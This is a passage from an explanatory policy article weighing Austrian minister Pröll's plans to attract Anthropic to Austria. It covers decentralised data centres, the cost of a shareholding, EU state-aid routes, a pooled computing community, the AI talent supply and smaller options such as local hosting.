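Pröll wants a network of small data centres rather than a gigawatt site. On 19 November he presented a plan called "small, green, decentralised", under which several sites around the country would run on renewable energy and work together like one large virtual data centre. Their waste heat would warm neighbouring schools, APA-OTS reports.

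That design works well for answering users' questions, because each request can go to whichever site is free. It is poorly suited to training a frontier model, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, and slow links between them leave expensive hardware idle. Labs do train across several sites, but these are usually huge campuses connected by dedicated fibre. Reaching one gigawatt would take 200 sites of five megawatts each.

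### The price of a shareholding

Pröll's "participation" of Anthropic in Europe might mean that Europeans buy shares. Since Anthropic went public on 19 November, anyone can work out the price. The stock's first-day close valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, **so 1% would cost about $17.5 billion.**

That is around €15.4 billion at the exchange rate DW used in July. It is one and a half times what the EU and all participating states together hope to spend on seven gigafactories, and about 3% of Austria's annual economic output. Austria's AI factory has a budget of €80 million, which would buy about 0.005% of Anthropic.

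Buying existing Anthropic shares on the stock exchange would pay their previous owners, so none of the money would build anything in Vienna. The holder of 1% could attend meetings and vote but could not tell Anthropic where to put its servers, and no shareholder could release the company from an order by the US Commerce Department. For the same money, Europe could build three gigafactories and own them outright.

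A stake might still make financial sense for a pension fund that expects the shares to rise. Austria could also participate for less money, for example by investing in a joint venture for a particular data centre and insisting on a say in how it runs.

### What governments may lawfully pay for

A large subsidy for one company normally needs the Commission's approval under the state-aid rules, but a government has several lawful ways to support a lab:

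- **Investment on market terms.** If Austria bought Anthropic shares at the price a private investor would pay, the company would get no special advantage and the purchase would not count as aid. This is the simplest route legally, but the most expensive.
- **Buying a service.** A public body can pay a lab for AI services after an open tender. The price must be in line with the market, and competitors must be able to bid. The EU chose a version of this approach for the gigafactories.
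- **Exempted aid.** Governments can pay for some research without prior approval. Under limits set in 2023, the exemption covers up to €35 million per company and project for industrial research. It does not cover aid that obliges the company to have its headquarters in the country that pays. Austria may only insist on a branch.
- **Individually approved aid.** A government can ask the Commission to approve a larger grant, usually by showing that the investment would not happen otherwise and would benefit Europe. In 2025 the Commission approved €227 million of Austrian aid for a chip factory that ams-Osram is building in Styria.
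- **A joint European project.** Several member states can fund an "important project of common European interest" under special state-aid rules.

Austria's €227 million grant to ams-Osram shows that it can lawfully give one technology company a large sum. The same amount would pay for about 5,000 chips at the gigafactory cost per chip.

A joint European project on AI was already in preparation when Pröll wrote his letter, and 17 member states were considering joining, but Austria chose a lesser role. The Federal Ministry of Innovation, Mobility and Infrastructure's *IPCEI (Important Projects of Common European Interest)* (2026), published five days after the letter became public, invites Austrian companies to take part only as associated partners. They get contacts and cooperation but no additional national or European money, and their projects must already have funding from elsewhere. Anthropic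 would be an odd fit in any case, because one of the project's aims is to create language models that do not depend on non-EU suppliers.

Pröll's November agenda also supports "EU Inc.", a proposed type of company with one set of rules across the Union. In January 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that founders would be able to register one online within 48 hours. That could make it much easier for a start-up to expand into another EU country. Anthropic would gain little, because it can afford lawyers and already has offices in several European countries. The new company form would also provide no funding, and an EU Inc. would still be a foreign person under a US order like the one in June.

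### Pröll's community for computing power

Pröll's most ambitious idea for spending public money is a European Community for Computing Power. States would share part of their capacity, invest together and help each other during shortages or failures. Researchers and companies could use the shared machines. His model is the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, from which the EU grew, and Austria is now looking for partner states, according to APA-OTS.

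Pooling computing power makes sense for a small country. Austria cannot afford a machine that is large enough for its busiest week and idle for the rest of the year, and a reserve in Finland would help if a site in Vienna failed. Pröll also wants to build on existing EU institutions, which should avoid some duplication.

The EuroHPC JU already lets states buy and share supercomputers, and the gigafactory tender pools their purchases. Pröll would need to explain what his community adds to them. He would also need to explain why other governments should join an Austrian scheme when Austria did not sign up to theirs and its main contribution, for now, would be a machine that has not been built.

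A frontier lab would need to reserve most of the pool for months at a time, which would be hard to reconcile with giving hospitals, universities and small companies a fair share. The scheme might help an Austrian start-up adapt an existing model, but it would not meet Anthropic's needs.

### Who would work there

Austria looks better placed on staff. WU Vienna's *AI Strength in Austrian Businesses* (2026) summarises a study of 2.86 million employment records from 2018 to 2025. Austria ranks third of 38 European countries for the specialisation and expertise of its AI workforce, and about 60% of its AI professionals work in Vienna. A lab could find people there for a small, strong team.

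A frontier AI lab would struggle to hire a large staff in Austria. The country ranks only 19th for AI specialists as a share of all workers. The number of people in the most specialised roles grew by 7.1% in 2025, down from 12.5% the year before. Only 6% of the AI workforce are beginners, compared with 23% in other occupations.

Austria also loses many of the people a lab would most want to hire. Over their careers, 17.2% of those who build AI systems leave the country, and the share is above 23% in generative AI and language processing. 44% of departures come in the first year of a job. The study's summary does not list destinations, so some of these people may have moved to Munich or Zurich rather than California.

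Pay is one likely reason. Anthropic has advertised research jobs in San Francisco at more than $300,000 a year, not counting shares, while experienced software developers in Austria commonly earn €60,000 to €90,000. This gap is a problem for Austrian employers, but it could make Vienna attractive to Anthropic, which could pay far less than in California and still outbid every local competitor. Some Austrians who left might then come home, though Anthropic would also take staff from universities and start-ups such as Ablatic AI.

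Austrian founders give other reasons for looking to the United States. *Trotz Trump* (Ecker, 2026) describes a trade fair in Maryland where 11 state governors competed for investors with land, faster permits and tax breaks. Sead Ahmetović, whose Vienna-based company runs a large conference for software developers, said that tech markets need capital, talent and a willingness to take risks, not calm. This contradicts Pröll, who put legal certainty first. A lab that went through the June order might disagree with Ahmetović, who sells conference tickets in Silicon Valley and has not been ordered to shut off his product.

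American policy also pushes some people towards Europe. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled foreign workers, and the June order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models. A researcher from India or Brazil might now prefer Vienna to the United States, but a lab could employ them just as well at its existing offices in London or Zurich, where they would have more colleagues.

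Mistral has already acquired Austrian experts without a gigafactory in Austria, which would have cost more. In May 2026 it bought Emmi AI, a Linz start-up that applies AI to engineering.

### A research site or a server hall instead

Almost all of the largest numbers above are based on a lab moving most of its work. Pröll's defenders can reply that he asked only to explore an "establishment", and that Austria could support a smaller one.

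A research site is the easiest to supply. Employing 100 researchers would cost €50 million a year, at a generous €500,000 each for pay, taxes and offices. They could run their experiments on chips in Indiana or Finland, so the site would need little more electricity than any other office. Austria could support some of their projects under the research exemption. The researchers would bring expertise and perhaps persuade a few graduates to stay, but the models would remain on the company's servers in America.

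Local servers would do more to protect access. To run a model for ministries, hospitals and other essential users, Austria could build a five-megawatt hall holding about 3,500 H100s. At the gigafactory cost per chip, this would come to €140 million to €175 million, roughly twice the budget of Austria's AI factory. The hall would use 44 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, less than 0.1% of national consumption, and would fit Pröll's plan for small, green sites well. Whether 3,500 chips would be enough depends on the model and how many people use it at once.

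Austria could pay to have an AI model hosted in the country without buying shares or winning approval for a subsidy. It could hold an open tender for an AI service and require the winner to keep a working copy of the model in Austria, run by staff there. Mistral or a European cloud company with a licence for Claude could bid against Anthropic. An American model hosted in Austria would still be subject to US export controls, so the contract should also require a second model that hospitals using the service could switch to the same night if they lost access to the first.
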